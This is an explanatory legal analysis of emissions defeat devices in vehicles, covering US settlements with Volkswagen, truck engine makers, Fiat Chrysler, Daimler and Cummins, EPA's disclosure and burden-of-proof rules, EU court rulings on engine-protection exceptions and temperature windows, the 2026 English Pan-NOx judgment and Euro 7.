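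The test imitated stop-and-go city traffic, as Truckinginfo's *Judge Approves Emissions Settlement* explains. In highway driving, the electronic control module switched the engine to a mode that saved fuel but produced more NOx, according to DieselNet's *US diesel engine makers reach $1 billion deal with the EPA* (1998). Long-distance trucks spend much of their working life cruising steadily, so this was plainly normal use, and saving fuel is not one of the exceptions. The government estimated the excess at more than 1.3 million tons of NOx in 1998, or 6 percent of all NOx from cars, trucks and industrial sources.

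The manufacturers paid a civil penalty of $83.4 million. They also agreed to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, recalls, rebuilding older engines and new emissions testing, and $109.5 million on other projects to reduce NOx. EPA's head called the devices "deceit devices". But the companies settled, so no court decided whether a fuel-saving highway mode fits the definition. The earlier Volkswagen and GM cases also settled without a court ruling on whether their devices fit it. In all these cases, the rule's reach depends on how the government read it and what the companies would pay to avoid a trial.

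EPA also changed the test. Under the settlement, the manufacturers had to pass additional tests designed to reveal new defeat devices. The Federal Register's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From 2004 and Later Model Year* (2000) then set out new test procedures for all heavy-duty diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year, to ensure they met the standards across a broad range of operating conditions. Changing the test is probably a better remedy than suing over one device at a time, because if the official test includes highway cruising, an engine with a high-NOx highway mode has to meet the limit with that mode switched on.

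### How Volkswagen's diesel software worked

Software in Volkswagen's diesels of model years 2009 to 2016 detected when a car was being tested. According to the notice of violation that EPA sent in September 2015, the software used signals including steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. Together, these signals matched the pattern of the federal test, which a car on the road almost never follows without anyone steering.

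When the signals matched, the engine computer ran what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", named after the dynamometer, and the car met the limits. At other times the computer ran a "road calibration", which made the NOx controls less effective. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers measured excess NOx from both the older cars, which stored NOx in a trap, and the newer ones, which treated it with urea.

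The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* page puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. For the larger 3.0-litre engines, the EPA's figure was up to nine times. The Jetta diesel's limit was 0.07 grams of NOx a mile, according to the EPA, so a car at 40 times the limit would emit 2.8 grams. The limit for diesel cars from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s was 1.25 grams, though the EPA cautions against simple comparisons between the two programmes.

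Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, describes the software as activating controls in the test that did not operate during regular use. The definition takes the controls' performance in the test as the baseline, and in normal use they performed below it, whichever mode the programmers thought of as the default. It is therefore no defence to say that the device improved emissions in the laboratory and did not reduce anything.

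The software sensed several parameters and changed the emission controls, so it was an AECD. It weakened those controls in virtually all ordinary driving. Engine protection could hardly justify this, because the engine would have needed protection on every road but never on the test rollers at the same speed. The exceptions for emergency vehicles and engine starting did not apply either. None of these findings required proof that the software detected tests, but the fact that it did ruled out most innocent explanations.

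The government's civil case covered about 590,000 vehicles. Volkswagen resolved it in three partial settlements, which a federal court in California approved between October 2016 and May 2017, according to EPA. The first settlement covered the 2.0-litre cars and was part of a package of up to $14.7 billion, which also settled claims that Volkswagen had deceived its customers.

Volkswagen also pleaded guilty to crimes in 2017. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* gives the penalties as a $2.8 billion criminal fine and another $1.5 billion in civil resolutions. The charges included defrauding the US government and obstructing a federal investigation, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Volkswagen’s Emissions Evasion*. Intent matters a great deal for crimes like these, but not in deciding whether the software was a defeat device.

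| Case | When the controls weakened | Vehicles or engines | Penalty, without repairs or projects | Penalty for each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 1974 | In cold weather | 25,000 (suspected) | $120,000 | $4.80 |
| GM Cadillacs, 1995 | With the climate control on | 470,000 | $11 million | $23 |
| Diesel truck engines, 1998 | In highway driving | 1.3 million | $83.4 million | $64 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | Whenever the car was not in a test | 590,000 | $4.3 billion, civil and criminal | $7,300 |

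These amounts are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would narrow the gap between the first row and the last but leave most of it. Differences in harm don't explain the gap either. If all 590,000 Volkswagens had driven 12,000 miles a year at 40 times the Jetta's limit, which overstates the problem, their excess emissions would have been about 21,000 tons of NOx a year. The truck engines emitted about sixty times as much in 1998, yet Volkswagen's penalty was about fifty times larger. Volkswagen's deceit and obstruction presumably account for much of the difference, along with tougher attitudes and the company's ability to pay.

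### Who has to prove what

The Code of Federal Regulations' rule for cars, section 86.1809-12 (*Prohibition of defeat devices*), forbids fitting a defeat device to any new vehicle. It also gives EPA an unusually strong position, well beyond the power to test cars outside the published driving cycles.

If EPA designates a design for investigation, the manufacturer must show "to EPA's satisfaction" that it contains no strategy that unnecessarily makes the controls less effective than in the tests. On request, the manufacturer must hand over detailed information about its test programmes, calibrations, algorithms and design strategies, including those for driving outside the tests. EPA can ask for an explanation without first reverse-engineering the software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) placed essentially the same burden on manufacturers while Volkswagen was selling its diesels.

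The heavy-duty rule, section 86.004-16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, omits the word "unnecessarily", which appears in the rule for cars. A manufacturer of truck engines must show that its design does not reduce the effectiveness of emission controls in normal use at all, unless one of the listed exceptions applies. The two rules may have the same effect in practice, since they have the same exceptions, but "unnecessarily" gives a car manufacturer a little more room to argue about engineering trade-offs.

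For cold weather, EPA has gone further and replaced part of the argument with arithmetic. Cars have one set of limits for the cold test and another for the standard test, and a manufacturer could once have hoped that nobody would look at the temperatures in between. EPA now draws a straight line between the two limits:

guideline at temperature T = cold limit + (T − 25) ÷ 43 × (standard limit − cold limit)

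Here T is in degrees Fahrenheit, and 43 is the difference between 25 and 68 degrees. Suppose the carbon monoxide limit were 10 grams a mile in the cold test and 4 grams at 68 degrees. At 46.5 degrees, halfway between 25 and 68, the guideline would be 7 grams. A car that emitted 8 grams would exceed the guideline, and EPA could investigate its design. If it emitted 11 grams, more than the cold limit itself, it would count under the regulations as having a defeat device "without further investigation". For hydrocarbons and NOx, the same result creates only a presumption that the car has one, which the manufacturer can rebut with evidence.

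For carbon monoxide in cool weather, EPA can establish that a car has a defeat device without finding the device itself. The reasoning is that a properly working car should not emit more carbon monoxide on a cool day than on a freezing one, and if it does, something in the design is probably responsible. This test is very hard to evade, but it could be unfair to a manufacturer whose car has an unusual but innocent fault.

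The manufacturer's burden of explanation mattered in the Volkswagen case. Road tests raised suspicions in 2014, and the company spent more than a year offering technical excuses. According to EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted to the software only after EPA and California made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. The regulators could withhold a certificate without proving fraud. Prosecutors faced the far higher standard for a criminal conviction, but the guilty plea meant they did not have to meet it at trial.

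### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The definition survived a major deregulation in February 2026. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed the agency's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and revised the defeat-device provisions for cars, but it kept the four exceptions and the manufacturer's burden of proof. The changes took effect on April 20.

Under the earlier text, which J. J. Keller reproduced in December 2025, a manufacturer had to show that its controls worked as well in normal use as they did in the driving cycles, the fuel economy tests or an air-conditioning efficiency test. EPA has since removed the air-conditioning test from this burden of proof. The change seems minor, since normal use still includes running heaters and air conditioners. Manufacturers must still submit an evaluation showing that emissions of several gases, including carbon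 dioxide and methane, do not jump at any point between 20 and 86 degrees.

Enforcement has changed more. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, the software that monitors emission controls and turns on the "check engine" light. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations. Most of these cases and investigations concerned a different sort of defeat device, the parts and software that workshops sell to owners who want to disable a truck's emission controls for more power or better mileage.

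The department took its reasoning from defence lawyers, who argued that the law does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software, so tampering with it can only be a civil violation. Career lawyers at EPA disagreed in an internal memo, arguing that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use and not only when new. The department had already won a conviction at trial in the case where the defence argument arose, and was now in effect conceding that it should not have brought the charge.

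Companies soon benefited. The law firm Sidley (2026) reported that in March it had obtained an early end to probation and relief from unpaid criminal fines for Rudy's Performance Parts, an aftermarket supplier. The government did not oppose the request.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) advises companies to remain cautious. Of the 189 defeat-device cases that EPA completed in its 2020–2023 enforcement campaign, only about 9 percent were criminal. The other 172 were civil and brought $55.5 million in penalties. Civil enforcement continues, at least officially, although EPA announced a "Compliance First" policy in December 2025 that favours quick compliance over punishment. A later administration could also prosecute current violations, because the time limit is five years.

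The new policy would probably not have spared Volkswagen from prosecution. It covers Clean Air Act charges of tampering with diagnostic systems, but Volkswagen also admitted to fraud and obstruction, and the department has kept pursuing some tampering defendants who face other charges. A manufacturer that used a defeat device but did not lie about it would face less risk of prosecution than before.

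In July 2026 EPA proposed another change, which would stop diesel trucks from losing engine power when they run out of exhaust fluid. The government itself had encouraged these power cuts, which are meant to give drivers a strong reason to refill the tank. Like a defeat device, a power cut makes a vehicle perform worse in a particular condition, but its purpose is to protect the emission controls, and the driver is almost certain to notice it.

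In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), environmental groups oppose the proposal. The numerical NOx limit would stay the same, but they say a truck without fluid can emit up to 100 times as much NOx. They estimate that if 2 percent of heavy trucks ran without fluid, the additional NOx would total 2.4 to 4.3 million tons between 2027 and 2055. The 2 percent is an assumption, and nobody knows how many drivers would let the tank run dry if their trucks kept their normal power. The groups also complain that EPA did not try to estimate the extra pollution.

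## How did European courts limit the engine-protection excuse?

The American manufacturers settled, so no judge in those cases had to decide how much danger to an engine justifies dirtier exhaust. European judges had to decide this because prosecutors and car buyers took manufacturers and dealers to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, narrowed the excuse in 2020 and again in 2022, until manufacturers could hardly ever rely on it. In July 2026 the High Court in London took a very different view of what counts as a defeat device.

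### The European definition

The European rule is in Regulation 715/2007, which sets the Euro 5 and Euro 6 emission limits. Article 3(10), as quoted in the CJEU's *GSMB Invest* (2022), defines a defeat device as a design element that senses some condition in order to change the emission controls and that weakens them in normal use. This definition combines the American definitions of an AECD and a defeat device.

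Article 5(2) bans defeat devices, with three exceptions. Two of them, for engine starting and for conditions that the official tests substantially include, are very similar to the American ones. There is no exception for emergency vehicles. The important difference is in the third exception. The American text allows a manufacturer to protect the vehicle against damage or accident. The European text requires a need for "protecting the engine against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle", and the word "and" became very important to how the exception was interpreted.

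European lawyers also use the term "defeat device" differently. Under the Regulation, a device that qualifies for an exception is still a defeat device, but a lawful one, so they call the unlawful ones "prohibited defeat devices".

### Wear is not damage

The first ruling, C-693/18 of December 2020, came from a French criminal investigation into a manufacturer that the Court called X. Prosecutors alleged that X had deceived buyers of its diesel cars. The cars had an exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) valve, which sends part of the exhaust back into the engine to reduce NOx. X's software detected the laboratory driving cycle and opened the valve wider during it. French testers found that some of the cars emitted 2 to 3.6 times as much NOx as in their approval tests, according to the judgment text in MRF's *CLCV m.fl* (2020), a Danish law report.

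X's design did benefit the engine. According to the Court's press release (reprinted by the Hungarian news site Debrecen Sun as *A manufacturer cannot install a defeat device*), an expert found that the cars would have emitted much less NOx if the valve had worked on the road as it did in the test. But the expert also found that the cars would have needed more frequent and more expensive maintenance, partly because the engine would have clogged up faster.

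The Court first held that software counts as an element of design. It also held that the EGR valve belongs to the emission control system, even though it prevents NOx from forming rather than removing it afterwards. The judges reasoned that because testers measure emissions at the tailpipe, it makes no difference where in the car a manufacturer reduces them.

Software that detects the test and improves the controls to pass it is therefore a defeat device. It remains one even if the controls work just as well on the road when a driver happens to drive the way the test prescribes.

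The judges gave "accident" and "damage" their ordinary meanings. An accident is sudden and unforeseen, and damage generally comes from a violent or sudden event. Clogging and ageing are neither, because they are predictable results of driving a car. The Court added that judges must interpret exceptions strictly, and that the ban would have no effect if manufacturers could turn down emission controls just to keep the engine clean. Only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving can justify a defeat device.

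The argument from ordinary meaning is the weaker of the two. The German government later objected that neither the German word *Beschädigung* nor the English "damage" is limited to sudden events. The CJEU conceded that they do not necessarily imply suddenness, but it kept its interpretation because of the argument about purpose. That argument is strong, since recirculation puts deposits into every diesel engine that uses it. If deposits were a sufficient excuse, every manufacturer could rely on it for the whole life of every such car.

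### The temperature window

The next cases concerned software that did not need to detect a test. In January 2011 an Austrian company, GSMB Invest, bought a Volkswagen Caddy with an EA 189 diesel engine from a dealer called Auto Krainer. Volkswagen updated the engine software in May 2017. According to GSMB Invest, the exhaust controls then worked fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres. Outside this temperature window, the software steadily reduced exhaust recirculation, eventually to zero, and NOx emissions rose above the legal limit.

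The dealer replied that every manufacturer of Euro 5 diesels used such a window and that the German approval authority considered it lawful. The software measured the temperature of the air entering the engine, which is on average 5 °C warmer than the air outside, so the dealer also disputed the figures, claiming that the controls worked fully down to 10 °C and did not switch off completely until −5 °C. The CJEU left the Austrian court to decide these facts and assumed in its answer that the window was 15 to 33 °C.

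On that assumption, the software was a defeat device. Normal use means real driving conditions as they usually are in the EU, not those of the laboratory cycle, and nobody disputed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal in Europe. The judges found support in a rule that required manufacturers to show the authority that the NOx treatment equipment would be hot enough to work within 400 seconds of a start at −7 °C. Such a rule would make little sense if the emission limits did not apply in the cold.

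The CJEU ruled on two other Austrian cases about temperature windows on the same day, July 14, 2022. In *IR v Volkswagen AG* (2022), it held that the ban applies whether the manufacturer installs the device in the factory or during a later repair. This mattered because Volkswagen had introduced the window in the update that was supposed to fix the cars.

### The manufacturers' best argument

After the 2020 ruling, wear alone could not justify the window. The dealer and the German government argued that wear can cause sudden danger. They said that when the air is too cold or too hot, recirculated exhaust leaves deposits that can jam the EGR valve. A jammed valve can make the car lose power without warning, perhaps while it is overtaking, or set fire to the particulate filter and then the whole car. They also said that nobody can predict when a valve will jam, and that regular maintenance does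 not rule it out.

This is a good argument because the first ruling depended on the distinction between gradual wear and sudden damage, and a valve that is expected to clog may still fail unpredictably.

The CJEU did not deny that this could happen. It made the excuse so demanding that the argument would rarely succeed:

- **Immediate risk.** The device must prevent an immediate risk of damage or accident to the engine, serious enough to create a specific hazard while someone is driving. The valve, its cooler and the particulate filter are not themselves part of the engine, so protecting them is not enough. Because of the word "and", the manufacturer must show a danger to the engine and also a danger to the safe operation of the vehicle.
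- **Strict necessity.** At the time of the approval, no other technical solution must have been able to avoid the risk. High research costs, expensive parts or more frequent servicing do not count.
- **Not most of the year.** A device that would operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions can never qualify, even if it prevents real accidents.

The last rule is less harsh than it sounds, because a manufacturer can choose a different design instead of letting engines catch fire. A car that is safe only with its pollution controls turned down for most of the year arguably should not be approved at all. The Court's own reason was that an exception applying more often than the ban would no longer be an exception.

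The dealer and the German government also argued that "need" should reflect the state of technology at the time of approval, and that judges should weigh the environment against manufacturers' economic interests. The Court answered that lawmakers had already considered those interests, including the cost of compliance, when they set the limits, and that it was then up to manufacturers to find the technology to meet them.

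This answer needs some qualification. The approval test at the time was a laboratory cycle, and lawmakers may have been thinking of the cost of passing it, not the cost of keeping exhaust clean on a mountain road in winter. On the other hand, Article 5(1) of the Regulation says that a car must be able to comply "in normal use", so manufacturers could have known that the requirement also applied outside the laboratory.

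### A worked example

Suppose a diesel car sold in Germany has software that reduces exhaust recirculation when the outside temperature is below 15 °C. The dealer in the Caddy case put Germany's average annual temperature at 10.4 °C.

The software is a defeat device because it senses temperature and makes the emission controls less effective on an ordinary cool day. Suppose the manufacturer proves that deposits could jam the valve below 15 °C and stop the car on a motorway, which is an immediate and specific hazard. Suppose it also proves that no sturdier valve or other exhaust treatment could have solved the problem when the car was approved, whatever the price.

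It then has to show that the device does not operate for most of the year. An average below 15 °C does not settle this by itself, since a country could have a few very cold months and a long mild season. But suppose the daily temperature rises and falls smoothly over the year, from 1.4 °C in midwinter to 19.4 °C in midsummer:

temperature = 10.4 + 9 × cos(θ), where θ goes from 0° at midsummer to 180° at midwinter

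The temperature is below 15 °C when cos(θ) is below 4.6 ÷ 9, or about 0.51, so θ must be more than about 59°. That covers 121 of the 180 degrees, or 67 percent of the year. The device therefore operates for about 245 days a year, and the manufacturer loses even if the danger to the engine is real.

With the dealer's threshold of 10 °C, the same calculation gives about 49 percent, or 177 days. The device would then narrowly escape the rule against devices that operate for most of the year, and a court would have to examine the danger and the alternatives. The five-degree difference between the outside air and the air entering the engine could therefore have decided a case. The judges didn't say how to count, and it isn't obvious whether a court should use days, hours or kilometres driven. Counting kilometres would help the manufacturer a little, because people drive more by day, when it is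 warmer.

### Compensation for buyers

A ban on defeat devices does not by itself compensate car owners. In the third Austrian case, *DS v Porsche Inter Auto GmbH & Co KG and Volkswagen AG* (2022), the CJEU applied consumer sales law. It held that a car with a prohibited defeat device lacks the quality a consumer can reasonably expect, and that the defect is not minor, even if the consumer would have bought the car anyway. That second finding matters because a buyer generally cannot cancel a sale over a minor defect.

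Sales law helps buyers against the dealer, but the main ruling on claims against the manufacturer is C-100/21, about a buyer who paid €29,999 for a used Mercedes C 220 CDI. German law allows claims for ordinary negligence if the defendant broke a law that protects individuals. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2023) explains that the German court therefore asked whether the approval rules protect the individual buyer as well as the public. The CJEU (2023) held that they do, and that a buyer harmed by a prohibited device must have a right to compensation from the manufacturer. This made claims much easier for German buyers who could not prove that a manufacturer had deliberately cheated them.

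National courts decide how to calculate the loss. In *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (August 2025), which concerned another temperature window, the CJEU accepted that a court may deduct the value of the buyer's use of the car and cap the award at 15 percent of the price, provided that the buyer still gets adequate compensation. A type approval does not by itself free the manufacturer from liability. For the Mercedes, the cap would be about €4,500, which is modest for one driver but adds up over hundreds of thousands of cars.

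### The English trial

About 1.6 million people sued diesel manufacturers in England under the same Regulation. Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026) calls the case the largest group action in English legal history. The trial ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and covered sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Lady Justice Cockerill gave judgment on July 10, 2026, and the manufacturers won on most points.

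British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after the end of 2020. The Court of Justice decided the case about clogging and test recognition two weeks before then, but it decided the temperature-window cases well afterwards, so the judge was free to depart from those.

According to the High Court's own summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense one or more parameters of the test, and its purpose, judged objectively, must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses a test. The owners had to show more than that the controls worked less well outside test conditions. On this reading, GM's Cadillac chip would probably be lawful because GM wanted to stop the cars stalling. Most temperature windows would probably be lawful too.

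This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the text. Article 3(10) does not mention a test. If a device had to recognise a test to count as a defeat device, the exception for engine starting would be almost unnecessary, because software that enriches the fuel in a cold engine does not detect tests anyway. However, the English reading does avoid treating every one of an engine's many temperature-sensitive settings as a suspected cheat. The parties had also agreed that these cars did not have to meet the emission limits outside the approval test. The Court of Justice had relied on the opposite view when it ruled on the temperature window.

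Leigh Day (2026), a firm representing the owners, reported that the judge found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample cars, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns. The devices included a Mercedes coolant-temperature device, which an update had removed by December 2015, and a fuel-injection strategy in some Euro 5 Peugeot-Citroëns.

The judge also said that if her definition was wrong, she would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from each of the lead manufacturers, but most of the allegations would still have failed. Some devices worked only outside normal driving conditions, which she limited to those that drivers meet commonly and regularly. In other cases, the owners had not proved that the controls became less effective. She thought that analysis on paper would usually be insufficient without test data, and that no method for isolating a single setting's effect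 on NOx was entirely satisfactory.

The English ruling widened the engine-protection excuse only slightly, and it helps manufacturers mainly because they will seldom need the excuse. The manufacturer has to prove it, and a risk to the engine must be immediate and create a specific hazard, as in the EU. But the judge also accepted safety reasons, such as danger to other road users, whereas the Court of Justice requires a danger to the engine as well.

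The owners did establish that they can sue manufacturers for breaking the rules, which Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) calls a significant consolation. According to *Various Claimants v Mercedes Benz Cars UK Limited and others* (Constable, 2026), the owners applied to cancel the damages trial set for October 26 after studying the judgment. Their lawyers said they would ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal, and Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot-Citroën, were considering their own appeals.

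### Euro 7: a ban without an exception

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, replaces the old wording with a ban on "manipulation devices" and "manipulation strategies". A manipulation device is any design element that makes a vehicle break the Regulation's requirements when driven outside a regulatory test, even though the vehicle appears to comply when tested. A manipulation strategy has the same result but need not involve an identifiable part of the car.

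The new definition does not require the device to sense anything, so a court would not have to ask what the software detects. It also covers falsified data about sensors, energy consumption, electric range and battery durability. A manufacturer that made an electric car's battery look healthier than it was would break the rule even if the car emitted no pollution.

The ban, in Article 4(5), has no exception for protecting the engine. Lawmakers instead allowed for some extra emissions in how test results are calculated. When testers check a car in "extended" driving conditions, which include colder weather, they divide the measured emissions by a set factor before comparing them with the limit. As with EPA's cold-weather guideline, manufacturers know in advance how much extra pollution they are allowed, and they do not have to argue that engine parts need protection.

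Euro 7's wording is narrower than the old definition in one respect. A device that weakens the controls but keeps the car within every limit used to be a defeat device, and still is in the United States. It does not seem to be a manipulation device under Euro 7, because the car complies. However, a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, asks authorities to interpret the ban broadly, in line with the Court of Justice's rulings, and to consider devices that reduce the controls' effectiveness. Recitals guide judges but cannot create a ban by themselves.

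From November 29, 2026, the Regulation requires authorities to refuse approval to new types of cars and vans that do not comply with Euro 7. The rules apply to all new cars and vans a year later, with exceptions for small manufacturers, and to new types of lorries and buses from May 2028.

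## What did disclosure cure, and what stayed unlawful?

Telling the regulator about a design that weakens emission controls meets a manufacturer's duty to report it, but the design may still be an illegal defeat device. A manufacturer can also break the law by failing to report a design that does no harm. Between 2019 and 2024, Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a total of almost $2.9 billion in American civil penalties to settle claims that they had concealed software and used it as a defeat device.

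### What manufacturers have to report

To get an American certificate, a manufacturer must list every AECD in the vehicle. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* (2011), it must state what each AECD senses and controls, and justify each one. If an AECD makes the emission controls less effective, it must justify the device in detail and explain why it is not a defeat device. The government relied on the same requirements against Cummins in 2024.

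The list of AECDs can be long. The Department of Justice (2020) noted in its complaint against Daimler that an engine computer may have 20,000 or more adjustable settings. Software that affects the emission controls can be an AECD even if it doesn't make the exhaust dirtier.

If EPA asks for further details, the manufacturer normally has 15 business days to answer.

The duty to disclose continues after certification. A manufacturer that changes a design during production has to notify EPA by the time it makes the change, and explain the reason and the effect on emissions. If it has already sold vehicles that differ from its application, it may not update the application to match them. Disclosing the change late may earn the manufacturer some goodwill, but it does not make those vehicles legal.

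### Why disclosure is not enough

An older application rule, still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), allows EPA to reject a manufacturer's justification for a reported AECD "by consideration of currently available technology." EPA may then refuse the certificate because the vehicle has a defeat device.

Suppose a manufacturer discloses that its software reduces exhaust recirculation on hot days to protect the engine. If other manufacturers' engines survive hot days with recirculation fully on, EPA can conclude that this engine does not need the software. The manufacturer then cannot sell the vehicle, even though it disclosed the software. This resembles the European requirement that no other technical solution could have avoided the risk, although the American wording does not address whether a manufacturer can cite cost as a justification.

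The newer rule also suggests that listing an AECD does not by itself make it lawful, since manufacturers must still explain why a listed AECD is not a defeat device.

The law is less clear when a manufacturer discloses everything, EPA grants the certificate, and EPA later changes its mind. The ban on defeat devices has no exception for devices EPA has approved, but the agency would have to explain why it had accepted the design before. The three settlements don't resolve this question, because in each case the government accused the manufacturer of leaving the software out of its certificate applications.

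### Why silence is a violation by itself

A certificate covers only vehicles that match the manufacturer's application "in all material respects". In the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cummins Inc* (2024), the government argued that a truck with an unlisted auxiliary emission control device (AECD) differs from the truck that EPA certified, so it has no certificate and selling it is illegal. Under this argument, the government doesn't have to measure the truck's emissions or prove what the engineers intended.

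The omission also violates a separate duty to give EPA the information it needs to check compliance. The government can therefore bring a claim for every uncertified vehicle and another for the failure to report.

The potential penalties for failing to disclose software are severe. For sales after November 2, 2015, the government sought up to $57,617 for each uncertified truck, but only up to $5,761 for each part that worked as a defeat device. It could also claim up to $57,617 per truck for disabling the emission controls, so using a defeat device did not carry a lower maximum penalty overall. But even the roughly 330,000 trucks whose undisclosed software did no harm exposed Cummins to a theoretical maximum of $19 billion, more than eleven times what it paid for all the violations.

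This is harsh on a manufacturer that forgets to list a harmless function. The justification is that EPA cannot tell whether an unlisted function is harmless until it knows about it, and a manufacturer that had to report only harmful functions would be deciding for itself which of its own functions were harmful.

### Fiat Chrysler: silence first, defeat devices later

In its *Notice of Violation* (2017) to Fiat Chrysler, EPA accused the company of failing to disclose at least eight AECDs in about 104,000 diesel Ram pickups and Jeep Grand Cherokees. EPA had concluded that the failure to disclose broke the law, but it had not yet decided whether any of the devices was a defeat device. It wrote that the company had so far failed to show that they were not.

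The California Air Resources Board's *Fiat-Chrysler notified of violations of federal and California air quality regulations* also treats failure to notify regulators of an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) as a violation in itself.

One of the eight AECDs used a timer to shut off exhaust recirculation while the engine cleaned its exhaust valves. This might have been acceptable if the other NOx control, which injects exhaust fluid, had removed more NOx in the meantime. EPA found that two other hidden AECDs sometimes prevented this. A regulator who had seen only the timer could easily have judged it harmless, which is a good reason to require a list of every AECD.

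The government added the defeat-device claim when it sued four months later, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint Against Fiat Chrysler Automobiles*. Fiat Chrysler settled in January 2019 for a $305 million civil penalty. EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations* gives a final count of 101,482 vehicles and states that the company knew it had to disclose the software.

The company also had to recall the vehicles and replace their software. According to EPA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Clean Air Act Civil Settlement Information Sheet* (2019), it had to disclose every feature of the new software that affected emissions. Because it had to remove the defeat devices, disclosing the old software would not have been enough.

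### Daimler: sixteen hidden features

Daimler left at least 16 auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs) out of its applications for about 250,000 Mercedes-Benz cars and Sprinter vans, according to the Department of Justice. The government called only "several" of them defeat devices, and left open whether further investigation would find more.

Most of the 16 AECDs concerned exhaust fluid. The vehicles injected it in two modes, and eight of the AECDs switched between them in response to conditions such as catalyst temperature or an error signal. The government identified two of these eight as defeat devices in every vehicle. One responded to how much fluid the vehicle had used and the other to exhaust flow. Three other AECDs controlled when the onboard diagnostic system ran its checks.

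The government alleged that Daimler wanted to boost sales. With the hidden features, drivers refilled the fluid tank less often, used less fuel and saw fewer "check engine" lights. Customers like these benefits, so they had little reason to complain, and the people who breathed the extra NOx could not tell where it came from. None of the benefits is among the permitted exceptions.

Daimler agreed in September 2020 to pay a civil penalty of $875 million, and the court approved the settlement in March 2021, according to EPA's *Daimler AG and Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*. The Department of Justice's *The U.S. Reaches $1.5 Billion Settlement with Daimler AG Over Emissions Cheating* puts the whole agreement at about $1.5 billion, including recalls, projects to offset the pollution and other payments.

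### Cummins: trucks that were illegal but no dirtier

The Cummins case separates the two violations best, because many of the trucks had hidden software but no alleged defeat device. Cummins made the diesel engines for nearly a million Ram 2500 and 3500 pickups from model years 2013 to 2023, and it applied for their certificates itself. The government alleged that every truck had at least one undisclosed AECD, and that in more than 630,000 of them, from model years 2013 to 2019, hidden software also worked as a defeat device.

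The other 330,000 or so trucks had hidden software that, as far as the government knew, did not increase NOx. Cummins's failure to disclose it "also violated the Clean Air Act", according to the California Air Resources Board's *Cummins Settlement Frequently Asked Questions*. But EPA did not require a recall of those trucks because there was nothing to repair.

In *Cummins*, the defeat devices were designed to save exhaust fluid in certain conditions, according to a presentation by an EPA lawyer (Meisenbach, 2024). Regulators uncovered them by asking questions, and late in the investigation Cummins disclosed one more auxiliary emission control device (AECD), which it had left out of its applications until model year 2023. If officials had looked only for extra pollution, they might never have asked about an AECD that caused none.

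Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty, which the Department of Justice's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc* calls the largest ever in a Clean Air Act case. EPA's *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement* attributes $1.642 billion of this to federal violations and the rest to claims under California law.

| Manufacturer | Vehicles | Undisclosed AECDs | Alleged defeat devices | Civil penalty | Penalty per vehicle |
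|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler (2019) | 101,482 | At least 8 | One or more of the 8 | $305 million | $3,000 |
| Daimler (2020) | About 250,000 | At least 16 | Several of the 16 | $875 million | $3,500 |
| Cummins (2024) | About 960,000 | At least one in every truck | In about 630,000 trucks | $1.675 billion | $1,700 |

The government did not publish separate penalties for failing to disclose software and for defeat devices. Dividing Cummins's penalty by only the 630,000 trucks with defeat devices gives about $2,700 per truck, much closer to the figures in the other two cases. This suggests that the software that was merely undisclosed added little to the penalty, although the amount of pollution and many other factors also affect a settlement.

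A smaller case gives a better idea of the penalty for nondisclosure when most of the engines are not over the limit. In March 2024 Cummins settled with California for $46 million, including about $32 million in penalties. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Cummins Inc. Settlement*, the company had made undisclosed changes to about 120,000 engines after the state certified them. Roughly 2,000 engines had undisclosed auxiliary emission control devices that raised emissions above the limits. The penalties come to about $270 for each changed engine, which is far less than in the other cases but still gives manufacturers a good reason to disclose changes.

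### Europe: official approval as a defence

The EU added a similar reporting duty in 2016, in Commission Regulation 2016/646. It distinguishes a car's base emission strategy, which runs by default, from an auxiliary emission strategy, which replaces or modifies the base strategy in particular conditions. The manufacturer must describe what each auxiliary strategy changes and when, and identify the strategies likely to be active during the official tests. The approval authority reviews this information, which stays confidential.

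The duty to disclose took effect only after the Volkswagen Caddy and other Euro 5 diesels were first approved. Manufacturers and dealers still argued that an authority had approved these cars or had regarded their temperature windows as lawful. German law can excuse a defendant who made an unavoidable mistake about the law. A manufacturer could try to prove such a mistake by pointing to an approval, or by arguing that the authority would have approved the device if asked.

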